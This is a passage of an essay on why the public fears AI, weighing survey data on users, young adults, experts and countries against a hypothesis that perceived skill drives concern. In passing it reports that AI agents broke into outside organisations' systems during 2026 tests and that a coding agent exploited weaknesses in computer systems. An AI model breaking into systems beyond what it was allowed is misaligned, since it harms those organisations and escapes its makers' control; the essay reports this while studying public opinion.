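Everyone in the experiment already had a ChatGPT account. Most were not experts, since only 30% used it at least once a week and 23% never used it. The researchers argue that complete beginners would probably have reacted more strongly, because even the group that worked unaided had some idea of what ChatGPT could do. That seems right for people who have never got round to trying it, but it is less clear for people who have refused to open an account because they think AI is dangerous. Using AI would have to change these people's minds to reduce the public's fear.

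The participants also answered right after doing the tasks, when ChatGPT's help was fresh in their minds, and nobody contacted them a month later to see whether the effect had lasted. The tasks were all short pieces of office writing and reading, where a chatbot is most obviously convenient. None of them involved anything that might show how AI could deceive people or break into a computer.

AI has become far more capable since July 2023, and half an hour with a current system that carries out long tasks by itself might be more impressive and more worrying than half an hour with a system from that time. The University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) acknowledges that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely.

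Haslberger and colleagues planned to repeat the study with a larger and more representative sample, but in November 2025 the university still described follow-up work as being in the future. *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, a new project by Haslberger, Gingrich and Emmenegger, is designed for 3,000 participants each in the United States and Germany. Each participant watches two videos, one of experts' predictions about AI and the economy and one that simulates meeting AI as a co-worker or a competitor. Both videos come in a positive and a negative version. The design could show whether a personal encounter influences people more than a forecast does. It will not replicate the 2023 result, because watching a simulated encounter is different from using ChatGPT and because the researchers are mainly interested in views on social policy.

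### Young adults use AI more and worry more

Concern about AI has grown among young adults in the United States, which would be surprising if using AI calmed people. Pew Research Center found that the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited had reached 55% by June 2026. Pew also found that 48% of Americans under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, ThePrint reported, compared with 40% of all adults, according to The Next Web.

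The same thing is happening in some other countries, but not in most. Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) covers 37 countries. In all 36 where Pew could compare age groups, people aged 18 to 34 were more likely than people aged 50 or older to have heard or read a lot about AI. In Spain, the shares were 67% and 16%. The younger group was also typically less likely to be mainly concerned about AI and more likely to be equally concerned and excited.

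In Sweden, the share of adults under 35 who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 24% to 45% in a single year, while the share among people aged 50 or older rose from 36% to 43%. Concern among young people also grew in Poland, Brazil, Japan and Australia. Young Swedes presumably knew no less about AI than they had a year earlier, so familiarity does not give lasting protection against worry.

It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the young people who use AI most are the ones who worry most. A group can contain many users and many worried people without their being the same people. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) makes it possible to check, because it reports the feelings of more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29 according to how often they use AI. The table shows the share who agreed that AI gave them each feeling, with the change since 2025 in brackets:

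| Feeling | All | Daily users | People who never use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 49% (not asked in 2025) | 69% | 28% |
| Excited | 22% (−14) | 44% (−18) | 4% |
| Hopeful | 18% (−9) | 38% (−11) | 2% |
| Anxious | 42% (no clear change) | 28% (no clear change) | 60% |
| Angry | 31% (+9) | 18% (no clear change) | 59% |

Daily users were less than half as likely to be anxious as people who never used AI, and less than a third as likely to be angry. This resembles the gap among adults in Gallup's 2025 survey. The same doubts about cause apply, because a 17-year-old who is already angry about AI may well refuse to use it on principle.

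In Gallup's figures, daily users became much less excited and hopeful over the year but not clearly more anxious or angry, although its report concludes that negative sentiment is rising "even among frequent users". Daily users made up only 22% of the sample, and their anger hardly changed while anger in the whole sample rose by nine points. Anger among everyone else must therefore have risen by about 11 or 12 points, so the growing anger of young Americans came mostly from those who use AI less often or not at all.

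More frequent use can hardly explain the change in mood either. According to Walton Family Foundation's *Walton-GSV-Gallup survey finds young people are feeling angrier about AI* (2026), 51% of the age group used AI at least weekly, only four percentage points more than a year earlier.

Young people came to see AI as less useful over the same period. The share who agreed that AI tools could help them finish work faster dropped by ten points, to 56%, and the share who thought AI could speed up learning dropped by seven, to 46%. Eight in ten thought using AI to get things done faster was likely to make learning harder for them in future. Among those with jobs, 48% said the risks of AI in the workplace outweighed its benefits, up from 37% a year earlier, and only 28% trusted work done with AI's help more than work done without it.

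Young people came to think AI less helpful and became angrier about it, which doesn't fit the skill hypothesis well. Helpfulness is not quite the same as skill, since a student may be angry because ChatGPT writes excellent essays, which teach the student nothing. But much of what these young people told Gallup concerns damage that ordinary use of AI could do to creativity, thinking and learning, and a mediocre program that everyone relies on can do such damage too.

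### Experts and the public

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public. The Next Web reported that in a 2024 Pew survey, 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The gap was even wider on how people do their jobs, where 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected a positive effect. The public was more hopeful about medical care, where 44% expected AI to help.

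Experts presumably have a good idea of what AI can do, so if impressive abilities were enough to cause fear, they should be among the most frightened people in the country. Their optimism is evidence against the simplest version of the skill hypothesis, but weaker evidence than the size of the gap between experts and the public suggests.

Experts choose their field, and a person who thinks AI will ruin society is unlikely to spend years building it. Someone who has built it has a career, and often a fortune, that depends on its success. Experts also tend to have well-paid work in which AI is already useful, so when they predict that it will improve how people do their jobs, they may be thinking of jobs like their own. The question does not cover the number of jobs, so an expert could expect both better work and fewer jobs.

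People who know AI well also know its weaknesses. In Luger and Sellen's interviews, the people who knew least about technology had expected the most from Siri. An AI researcher who has watched a model fail at simple things may rate its present abilities lower than a member of the public who has only read about its successes. Nobody can say which group perceives AI as more skilled without asking both to rate the same systems.

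Pew's question about the next 20 years is also a poor measure of fear of AI takeover. A scientist might think there is a 90% chance that AI will do enormous good and a 10% chance that it will wipe out humanity. She could truthfully tell Pew she expects a positive effect and still fear extinction more than most people who expect a negative one. Most experts can be optimistic while a minority are very afraid. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic scientist who put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, shows that someone can know AI deeply and fear it greatly.

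Pew's comparison is also from 2024. Since then, AI agents have broken into companies' systems and leaders of AI companies have called for a slower pace. Both experts and the public may have changed their minds.

### Which AI have people tried?

Even daily users may not know what the best AI systems can do. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* summarised an April 2026 argument by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, that people disagree about AI's progress partly because they have used different versions of it. Some people tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode, saw it make silly mistakes, and formed their opinion then. Others pay for the newest models and use them for programming, mathematics or research in programs such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which let a model edit files and run commands. In Karpathy's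 example, the free voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions" while the paid Codex spent an hour reorganising an entire body of code, or found and exploited weaknesses in computer systems.

Karpathy gave two reasons why AI had improved so unevenly. One is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times and developers adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. This works best when a computer can check the result. A computer can run code and immediately check whether it passes its tests, but it has no comparable way to check whether a wedding speech is moving. The other reason is that businesses pay well for programming, so AI companies assign more staff to it.

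Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, added that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the written version. When he asked for its knowledge cutoff, it gave April 2024, which suggested a model from the GPT-4o era. This is not proof, because chatbots can be wrong about their own training, and OpenAI may have replaced the model since. But if he was right, people who spoke to ChatGPT in April 2026 were using technology from about the same time as the voice that caused the dispute with Scarlett Johansson two years earlier.

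Willison remarked that the AI people can talk to feels like it should be the smartest one. Speaking is the most humanlike way to use a chatbot, so people could easily assume that the voice version is the most advanced. It is actually one of the weaker AI products, but someone who laughed at Siri and then heard ChatGPT's voice mode answer a question badly might judge AI as a whole by it and conclude that talking machines had hardly improved in 15 years.

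The way Americans use chatbots makes Karpathy's account plausible. According to The Next Web, chatbot users most often mentioned searching for information (42%), followed by entertainment (25%) and making or editing pictures and videos (24%). Only 21% of workers used AI in their jobs, so most people have probably not watched a model work through a long programming task, whichever version they have. But roughly two-thirds of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, so a few silly answers had evidently not convinced them that progress had stopped. People also learn about AI from the news, which covers its successes and break-ins more than its everyday mistakes.

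#### What the argument would mean for fear

Karpathy was explaining disagreements about AI's ability, not its danger, but combined with the skill hypothesis, his argument could explain why people who use AI are calmer than those who do not. People who have never used a chatbot may be afraid because they know it only from reports of what it can do and imagine something very powerful. Casual users run into its mistakes and relax. Professionals who give long tasks to the strongest models might become worried again, because they see abilities that casual users miss.

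Nobody seems to have tested whether fear follows this pattern, and the surveys described here cannot be used to test it. Gallup recorded how often people used AI, but "daily use" covers both a teenager who asks a free chatbot for jokes and an engineer who supervises several coding agents. If engineers are a small minority of daily users, even great fear among them would barely affect the average. They may well be the calmest users, since they benefit most from the software and choose when to run it.

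A survey could begin to settle this by asking people which product they use, whether they pay for it, whether they type or speak, and what they last used it for. It would also need to ask how capable they think AI is and, separately, how worried they are about jobs, misuse and AI takeover. If Karpathy is right, people who use paid versions for technical work should rate AI's abilities higher than other users. If the skill hypothesis is also right, they should be more worried than casual users with similar incomes and occupations. But people who pay for AI probably liked it more to begin with, so the survey might find them calm even if the strong models had increased their fear.

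Random assignment would deal with that problem. Researchers could take people who use only free chatbots and give half of them a month's subscription to the strongest available model, while the other half keep using the free version. Both groups would do the same few long tasks, such as building a working website or checking a year of household accounts, because people who only ask for recipes may never notice the upgrade. They would rate AI's skill and their own worries before the month, at the end of it, and again some months later.

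If the first group came to see AI as more capable and more worrying, that would support both Karpathy's argument and the skill hypothesis. If they saw it as more capable but were no more worried, Karpathy would be right about what people miss, but missing it would not explain why they are calm. If their opinion of AI's skill did not change, the free versions would not explain what people think of AI.

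AI companies could run a cheaper test without recruiting anyone. They occasionally replace the model behind a free product, and millions of people start using a better one whether or not they wanted it. A company could give the new model to a randomly chosen half of its users a few weeks early and ask both halves the same short questions. Voice mode would suit this test because the company could keep the voice exactly the same while putting a much stronger model behind it. Unlike the Duplex and GPT-4o demonstrations, this test would change only the assistant's skill.

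## What else shapes concern besides perceived skill?

Australians are three times as likely as South Koreans to be more concerned than excited about AI, although people in both countries can use much the same chatbots. Perceived skill could explain this gap if Australians thought AI was far more capable, but people also differ in whom they trust, what they hope AI will do for the economy, what they hear in the news and which films they have seen.

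### The same systems, different levels of worry

Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, reported how people in 25 countries answered Pew's question about AI in daily life. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and Americans separately in March and June. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. The table covers 12 of the countries:

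| Country | More concerned than excited | Trust own country to regulate AI | Have heard or read a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 44% | 47% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 45% |
| Australia | 49% | 65% | 44% |
| Brazil | 48% | 36% | 22% |
| Greece | 47% | 22% | 34% |
| Canada | 45% | 64% | 41% |
| Germany | 29% | 70% | 51% |
| Japan | 28% | 41% | 53% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 46% | 17% |
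| Israel | 21% | 72% | 36% |
| India | 19% | 89% | 14% |
| South Korea | 16% | 55% | 21% |

The first column understates concern in some countries. In South Korea 61% felt equally concerned and excited, the largest share of any country surveyed, so 77% were at least as concerned as they were excited. The Australian figure was 87%, so the gap between the two countries is ten points on this measure, compared with 33 in the first column. In India about a quarter of people chose none of the three answers, and 26% of those who did choose one were mainly concerned.

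Pew did not ask how capable people thought AI was. An Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025, asked a slightly closer question, whether they expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore did, compared with 67% across all the countries. People in these four countries were also more excited than nervous about products that use AI. People who expect profound change may not think AI is especially skilled, but they probably think it has some ability. These results suggest that expecting a lot from AI is not enough to make people afraid of it.

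### Trust in government

People may worry less about a powerful technology if they expect their government to keep it in check. Figures from Poushter and colleagues give this some support. Across all 25 countries, the correlation between trust in one's own country to regulate AI and the share who were mainly concerned is about −0.5, so differences in trust could account for roughly a quarter of the variation in concern between countries. Without India, the correlation weakens to about −0.4.

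People in Australia and Canada are both trusting and concerned, which is hard to explain if trust reduces concern. The Japanese are less trusting than Americans but much less concerned, and South Korea, the least concerned country, has exactly the median level of trust.

Trust may also result from people's feelings about AI. In Greece, 51% of those who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 16% of those who were mainly concerned. Distrust could have caused the concern, or people who already disliked AI could have doubted that anyone would manage it well.

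Comparing political parties partly gets round this problem, because trust can change with the party in power while AI stays the same. In most of the 25 countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats did so in March 2025, when a Republican was president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) confirms that Republicans had previously been the less trusting party. If distrust of government causes fear of AI, Democrats should have become more afraid as they lost trust. In the ABC News poll of October 2026, they were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction, but the poll had no earlier reading to show whether their fear had grown.

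The wording of the question also affects how much trust in government regulation surveys find. Stanford HAI reports that only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", the lowest share of any country surveyed. Pew found 44% when it asked about regulating AI "effectively".

### Hopes for the economy

Differences in concern between countries match expectations about jobs more closely than they match trust. According to Stanford HAI, more than 60% of people in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67% in the United States and 68% in Canada expected it to eliminate jobs and disrupt industries. Pew surveyed seven of these eight countries and found concern at 50% in the United States, 45% in Canada and between 16% and 35% in the other five. The job percentages should be checked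 against the original survey, because the chart beside them in the *AI Index* shows answers to a different question, about innovation and regulation.

Two people can agree completely about how capable an AI system is and still react to it differently, depending on how hopeful they are about its economic effects. If a system can do an accountant's work, someone who expects accountants to lose their jobs will see it as a threat, while someone who expects new firms to open because accounting has become cheap will see it as good news.

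Workers in some of the calmer countries also use AI more. A University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries found that over 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. The survey was online, and its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians overall, but the differences between countries remained after the researchers allowed for age and education. This fits the earlier finding that users are calmer than non-users, though it is again unclear whether using AI makes people calmer or calmer people are more likely to use it.

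People in a country that is hopeful about AI can still grow more worried about it. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Indians who said AI products made them nervous rose by 14 points, the sharpest rise in the Ipsos survey, while the share who were excited about them rose by two.

### How much people have heard

If news coverage frightens people, concern should be higher in countries where more people have heard a lot about AI. Across the 25 countries, the correlation is positive but weak, about 0.36, and could be due to chance. Brazil and Japan go against this pattern. Only 22% of Brazilians had heard or read a lot about AI and 48% were mainly concerned, while in Japan the figures were 53% and 28%.

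Within many countries, however, people who have heard more about AI are more likely to be excited about it. Poushter and colleagues found that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. People who like AI probably read more about it, which would hide any fear the news causes.

Pew's question also measures how much people have heard, but not what they heard. A Japanese reader may have seen many articles about robots caring for the elderly, while a Brazilian reader may have seen a few about fraud. To test the media explanation properly, researchers would need to compare the tone of each country's coverage with changes in opinion there.

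### Able, but on whose side?

People who think AI is very capable may still disagree about whether it will act in their interests. In August 2023, researchers asked 1,506 Americans about the two separately. They recruited participants online to match the population's mix of gender, age, ethnicity and education, and described five uses of AI in each of education (such as grading), health care (such as helping to diagnose diseases) and the creative arts (such as composing music). For each use, participants rated from 1 to 5 how capable the AI would be. They also rated how far they agreed that using it would be in the best interest of the students, patients or audience, which the researchers called benevolence.

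In the study, participants rated AI's ability above its benevolence in all three fields, with the widest gap in education. They thought AI that makes art was highly capable but lacking in benevolence, and one objected that it had used "art from online artists without their consent". Another thought AI was very capable in 99% of cases, and worried about whoever had programmed it.

The result for health care is uncertain because one passage of the paper describes the opposite pattern, with benevolence rated above ability. The two scales also had different labels ("mostly capable" and "agree"), so a higher average for ability does not strictly prove that people trusted it more. The survey shows that people separate ability from good intentions, but the researchers did not report how worried people were, so it is unclear which of the two frightens them.

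#### Differences that perceived skill does not explain

AI users are calmer than non-users, and the same survey suggests that this is not because using a chatbot lowered their opinion of it. In health care and education, people who had used a text or image generator rated AI as slightly more capable than other people did, and in the arts they rated it about the same. People who knew more about AI rated it as more capable in all three fields. They also thought it more benevolent in health care and the arts, though less so in education. If these patterns held in later surveys, users were calm despite a fairly high opinion of AI's skill.

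Perceived skill does not explain the age gap in concern well either. In the summer of 2023, older Americans were much more concerned about AI than young ones, yet age made no significant difference to how capable people thought AI was. Perceived benevolence explains the gap no better, since older people rated AI as slightly more benevolent in education and about the same elsewhere. The analysis controlled for knowledge and experience of AI, which probably differ by age, so it may have hidden a simple difference in how old and young people rated AI.

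In many countries, women are more likely than men to be mainly concerned about AI. In Britain, 47% of women and 32% of men were. In the American survey, men rated AI's ability in health care slightly higher than women did, and the ratings did not differ significantly in the other two fields. The skill hypothesis would therefore predict that men worry more. Men were also more inclined to think that AI in health care would serve patients, so trust in its intentions might explain a little of the difference in concern.

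Stanford HAI describes 68 forecasts in which experts consistently expected faster AI progress than the public did. On questions about what AI would be able to do, the two groups agreed in only 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Although the public expects less of future systems, it is much more pessimistic about AI's effects.

#### Why good intentions matter more as skill grows

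Skill makes an agent better at whatever it, or its owner, is trying to do. As a burglar becomes more skilled, people fear him more, but they fear a surgeon less as she improves. If AI is similar, skill should raise worry among people who distrust the companies behind it and lower worry among people who trust them. An average over both groups could then show almost no effect, even though skill strongly affected worry in each group.

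In Pew's February 2026 survey, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it, according to The Next Web. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed polling mainly from North America and Europe and found low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves.

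Most people can't inspect an AI system's software, so they have good reason to judge the system by the organisation that runs it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, notes that trust in an institution can substitute for confidence in its AI systems. A patient who trusts her hospital will probably accept its diagnostic program without knowing how accurate it is.

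Distrust of companies explains some worries that the assistant's perceived skill cannot, such as the fear that a speaker in the kitchen records private conversations. It explains fear of takeover less well, because someone might believe that an AI company means well and still doubt that it can control what it builds. That doubt is about the company's skill, and it is harder to dismiss when the AI system is more capable.

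Researchers could test whether intentions decide how people react to skill by describing the same AI system to four groups. Two groups would read that it performs at a beginner's level and two that it outperforms experts. In each pair, one group would read that a trusted public hospital runs the system and the other that a company with a record of misusing data does. If intentions do decide the reaction, reading that the system outperforms experts should raise worry more when the company runs it than when the hospital does.

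### The incidents and warnings of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, Americans heard that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, that researchers feared human extinction, and that the heads of leading AI companies wanted development to slow down. This news could easily raise fear of AI, but it makes the skill hypothesis hard to test. A break-in shows both that an agent is skilled and that its makers did not fully control it, so a reader who becomes afraid could be reacting to either.

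The warnings are just as ambiguous. When a chief executive calls for slower AI development, people may conclude that his products are more powerful than they had realised. They may also trust him more for admitting the danger, or less because he keeps building the products.

Polls do not show a large change in concern afterwards. Pew Research Center's latest survey came before most of these events became public, and the later Reuters/Ipsos polls found little or no change, nothing like the jump in early 2023.

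Perhaps most people had already made up their minds and saw the break-ins as confirmation, or perhaps they worried more without changing their answers. In the experiments described earlier, headlines about catastrophe did raise concern, but people answered soon after reading them. A headline read in August may have little effect on an answer given in October.

It would help if researchers surveyed the same people before and after the next incident and also asked them whether companies seem less in control of AI.

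### Films about machines that rebel

People often mention films when they talk about AI takeover, as Ken Jennings and the truck driver Ron Theusch did. Such remarks show that films give people a way to talk about takeover, but they don't show that films made anyone afraid.

A correlation between watching films about intelligent machines and fearing AI would not show that the films cause the fear. People who already find these machines alarming may enjoy films about them, and science fiction fans may also be keen on technology, which would make the films look reassuring. Biały and colleagues list cultural narratives as an influence on public attitudes, but nearly 60% of the studies they reviewed were surveys and only 12.4% were survey experiments, so most of that research could not establish cause.

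The timing of recent changes in public concern counts against films as the explanation. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, almost four decades before concern jumped in 2023. No film explains why worry has since grown among people under 30 and fallen among people in their fifties. Films could better explain why many Americans were already pessimistic about AI in 1987, when they had to imagine a capable system and could easily draw on stories to do so.

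Fiction also seems to be a weak explanation for differences between countries, though it is a popular one. Japan's best-known fictional robot, Astro Boy, is a hero, and the Japanese are less concerned about AI than Americans. But concern is about as low in Germany (29%) and Sweden (31%), which have no comparable tradition of friendly robots, as it is in Japan (28%). Hollywood's films are also popular in many countries where concern is low.

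A simple experiment could test whether fiction affects concern about AI independently of perceived skill. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch a film in which machines seize power, a film in which a machine is a loyal friend, or an equally tense film without machines. A month later, they could ask participants how much they fear an AI takeover and how capable they think current AI is. If the first film raised fear of takeover without changing the capability rating, that would suggest fiction can raise concern without making AI seem more skilled.

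### What adds to skill, and what could replace it

Trust and economic hopes mostly shape concern in combination with perceived skill. They influence whether people see a capable system as good or bad, and they would matter much less if AI could do nothing useful. For example, a Greek who distrusts the government has little reason to fear job losses from a program that can only set timers. Privacy is an exception, because a company can misuse recordings from even a very limited assistant.

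Films and warnings could replace perceived skill as a source of concern, at least about takeover, because they can make people afraid of machines that do not yet exist. News of real incidents is harder to classify because it changes both what people think AI can do and how much they trust its makers.
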